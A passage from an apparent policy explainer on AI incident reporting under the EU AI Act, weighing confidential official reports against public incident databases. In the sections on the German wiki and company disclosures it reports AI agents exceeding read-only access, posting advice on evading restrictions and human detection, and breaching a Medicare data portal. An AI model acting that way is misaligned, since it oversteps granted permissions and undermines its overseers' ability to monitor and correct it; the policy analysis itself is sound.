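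The news-based databases also lack a reliable measure of what they miss. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Schwab and colleagues treat these figures as a sign of a rising trend, not as a complete record. Mengesha and colleagues found a lean towards English-language coverage, which suggests that the gaps are largest where few English-language reporters work.

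The law should narrow that gap within the EU, because a provider has the same reporting deadline whether its system injures someone in rural Latvia or in Berlin.

Outside the EU, official reports will seldom make up for thin press coverage. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's SB 53 has since added duties concerning "critical safety incidents".

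Schwab and colleagues examined the primary legal and policy texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. They covered four areas, including serious incident reporting, and recorded both the rules they found and the absences they confirmed. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Where duties to report incidents existed, they mostly came from older laws for other purposes and applied to businesses that use or sell AI applications, not to the developers of the models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding provider obligations in the sample, but until such drafts become law, an AI failure in Nairobi or Lagos is likely to enter an international record only if someone writes about it.

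## Will the reports be published, and why do maintainers want independent databases?

The AI Act does not require anyone to publish a serious incident report. Neither Article 73 nor Article 55 gives the public, researchers or other companies a right to read what a provider sends to the authorities.

Article 78's confidentiality rules also require everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as investigations, legal proceedings and national security. Article 55(3) extends these rules to what the AI Office learns about general-purpose models. Article 78 protects particular interests and leaves room for warnings, so an authority could publish a summary that harmed none of those interests, but it has no duty to do so.

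The Act's public database, which the Commission must set up under Article 71, registers high-risk systems, not incidents. An entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on the market. A job applicant in Lyon could look up the recruitment tool from the earlier example and find out who makes it, but not that it had rejected people with North African names. If the provider recalled the tool, the entry would show the recall but not what led to it. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

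Some incidents may become public through product alerts. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents in accordance with Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law. Article 20 relies on the rapid alert system for dangerous products, now called Safety Gate, whose public website shows selected information about the product, the risk and the measures taken. An alert could reveal, for example, that a country had withdrawn an AI-controlled toy. The system is much less suited to a biased lending model. Article 20 was also written for measures against risky products, whereas Article 73 of the AI Act requires a notification even if the authority has taken no action. The draft guidance does not specify which notifications the public will see.

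The final guidance could clear this up, and the Commission has received detailed comments on the draft. *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) is an expanded version of the response from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published because the official form had an extremely short character limit.

Anyone living in the EU can also ask the Commission for a report under Regulation 1049/2001, the law on access to documents. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15. It can refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. The applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to court. Companies that object to disclosure do not always win. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European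 Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report that PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep secret. A researcher might therefore get a redacted incident report, though probably not until the investigation had ended. National laws govern requests to national authorities.

### The report on the German wiki

On 4 September 2026 a research group called the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German site for programmers. The agents were only allowed to read the site but found a way to write to it. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that they left more than 18,000 posts, sharing answers and advice on how to get around their restrictions and avoid human detection. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

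When journalists asked the Commission about it on 7 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report," according to an AFP story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned.

The Commission withheld the date of the report. That date matters because the takeover happened in the spring. As The Next Web notes, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the takeover for weeks before saying anything publicly.

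The report may not have been about the wiki. The Next Web, relaying Reuters, understood Regnier to mean that it was. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) mentions only "an incident report from OpenAI". On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, or Euractiv may be wrong. A public list of reports, even one with only titles and dates, would settle the question.

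If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it may have done more than the law required. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the Code of Practice do not cover this kind of event either. Hennis suggests that OpenAI may have had a reason to report it anyway, because it had just told the public that disclosure practices needed to expand and a narrow reading of the Act would have looked bad.

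The Commission has since asked for more than the companies volunteered. It first used its new powers in August, when it requested information from leading developers it did not name, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after the AI Office found their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient (Bot Mutiny, summarising Euronews). According to Uuk, it emerged in November that the Commission had also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

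Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Outsiders, including database editors, work from press briefings and unnamed sources, and they know roughly what the Commission asked but not what the companies answered.

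### Should the public be able to read them?

The usual argument for secrecy is that engineers will put less in a root cause analysis if they expect competitors and claimants' lawyers to read it. This argument is strongest for voluntary schemes, where people can stop reporting. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for not reporting, or for giving the Commission incomplete information about a general-purpose model. But a company can meet a legal duty with a report so carefully drafted that nobody learns much from it.

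Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots in the United States can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the accounts. This would work for hiring software, because it has many vendors, but it would not work well for the most capable models. Everybody would recognise an anonymised account of the Hugging Face breach, for example.

Trade secrets and security are good reasons to withhold parts of a report. A precise description of how an agent left its test environment could help somebody repeat the attack. Security researchers who find software flaws wait for a fix before they publish, and regulators could do the same.

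Companies also fear that readers will treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's template for general-purpose models repeats the Code's assurance that it isn't, as act legal notes. That assurance may help in court, but it won't stop a newspaper from ranking companies by their number of incidents. The company with the best monitoring could rank worst because it detects more of its incidents.

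However, only the company and the regulator can learn from a secret report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI policy research organisation, notes that the EU does not require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry. Some developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, privately exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities under an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but hospitals and small software firms do not benefit from it. The Future of Life Institute also describes the agreement as narrowly scoped and unclear in its details.

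Publication would also let outsiders check the regulator. The European Commission gives public trust as one aim of Article 73. If outsiders cannot see how many reports arrived or what the authorities did with them, that trust has to depend on visible results such as recalls and fines.

Other reporting laws have drawn the line in different places:

| Regime | What companies report | What the public can read |
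|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | An annual anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
| US order of 2021 on automated driving | Certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Individual reports in downloadable files, with some details withheld |
| US rules on medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Individual reports in a searchable database, without patients' identities or trade secrets |

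The two older American regimes weaken the claim that mandatory reporting needs secrecy. Manufacturers kept filing reports even though the public could read them, and under the medical device rules a report is not necessarily an admission of fault. It is harder to know how much franker the reports would have been if they had been confidential. Carmakers could ask the road safety agency, NHTSA, to withhold their narrative of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla often did. NHTSA also warned readers against comparing companies by raw counts, because some had more vehicles on the road or better ways of detecting a crash.

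Regulators can also publish incomplete data. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the US Food and Drug Administration had let some device makers file malfunction reports outside its public database. Kaiser Health News counted more than a million such incidents since 2016. The agency ended the practice and released the data only after this reporting.

California's approach is closer to the EU's. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the annual summary will combine cases without naming companies. The law's reporting threshold is also high. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it, so the first summary probably won't include the breach, even though it is the best-known AI incident of 2026.

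### What the maintainers argue

The AI Incident Database was originally created because, as McGregor wrote in a 2021 paper, AI systems were causing harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies kept repeating the same mistakes. Engineers need to be able to look up a failure before building something similar. If reports are confidential, only regulators can look them up. Regulators could pass on the lessons through guidance and technical standards without naming anyone, but this takes years, and engineers would see only what the regulator considered important.

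McGregor does not present this as a reason to keep governments out. His call for federal statistics and his advice on setting up other catalogues suggest that he wants more records, including official ones.

Pownall's main concern is openness about the systems themselves. AIAAIC holds that people should know when an automated system is assessing or steering them and should be able to understand how it works. Its repository therefore includes controversies over secrecy as well as injuries, and it values independence from industry for the same reason. AIAAIC can start from the complaint of someone the provider has ignored.

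A regulator is also independent of the company, and it can demand the logs, which AIAAIC can't. The databases depend on donors or sponsors, and on reporters who often get the technical facts from the company. The OECD is independent of the companies but belongs to governments, some of which enforce the AI Act. Independence is therefore valuable because it lets a database record an allegation without the permission of the company or the regulator, not because it makes the database more accurate than an official file.

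The OECD aims to give governments evidence about AI risks across borders. It has drawn up a common reporting framework with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. All three databases accept cases from anywhere, including cases well below the Act's threshold.

Broad coverage has a drawback, as the monitor's entry on a swearing chatbot shows, and lawmakers could broaden the Act's own coverage, for instance by adding near misses. Official reports could also form a worldwide record, without relying on the news, if enough countries used the same form. The Commission says it wants its approach to align with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. But few countries currently require such reports, so an official worldwide record is mostly a future possibility.

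Open data is a more immediate advantage. Researchers can download copies of the AI Incident Database, reclassify the cases and publish results that others can check. They can't do this with confidential reports. AIAAIC's data are only partly open, though, and even an open dataset can be a poor sample of the incidents that occurred.

### What outside researchers add

People who do not run the databases put more weight on checking what companies tell regulators. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies attacked and the AI developers. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Brando Benifei, an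 Italian member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to get access to models and run its own evaluations "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting".

None of them was arguing for news-based databases in particular, and researchers, not database editors, discovered the wiki posts. A regulator can also read the newspapers, but a database adds a list that somebody keeps up to date after news coverage stops. An official who went through its European entries once a month to ask why some had no matching report would notice the RubyGems case immediately.

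For now, only officials can make this check, by comparing their files with the databases. Database editors can't see the official list, so they can't tell whether a regulator has missed a case or is quietly working on it.

### When companies disclose incidents themselves

One counterargument is that companies have started to publish their own incidents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. This is a change from November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a framework meant to speed up reporting and described further cases in the same post.

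These disclosures contain details that no journalist could have obtained. GovAI says the voluntary investigations, including the one into the Hugging Face breach, produced concrete lessons for safer systems, although their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Database editors can use each published case as another source.

But the company still chooses what to publish and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) makes this point about AI breakouts generally, and the delays in two cases support it. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki takeover only after outsiders had exposed it. In the other case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age.

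A company's account may also be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI and the researchers who exposed the RubyGems activity still disagree about what the agents did there, and a database can keep both versions under one incident number. OpenAI's 19 cases also concern only one company's agents, and a little-known vendor of hiring software is under far less pressure to publish anything.

### Combining the two

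CSET proposes a hybrid of three reporting channels because each has limitations on its own. Companies would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily. A third channel, which CSET calls citizen reporting, would take cases from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All three would use a standard set of information, and an independent agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents, as transport accident boards do.

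CSET wrote this for the United States, but parts of it already exist in Europe. The AI Act provides the mandatory reporting channel, and Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. But a complaint does not create a public record, and no independent board investigates AI incidents. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some protection to companies that report early and candidly. This protection might address the worry about candour better than keeping reports secret.

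The simplest way to link official reports with news-based databases would be a short public notice. When an authority closed a case, it could publish the date, the system, the type of harm and the corrective action under a reference number, leaving out trade secrets and anything that might endanger an investigation. Article 78 appears to allow this. The AI Incident Database could attach the notice to an existing entry or open a new one, since its editors already rank regulators' notices above journalism. The OECD's criteria could supply a common format, and researchers could then see which incidents appear in only one of the records.
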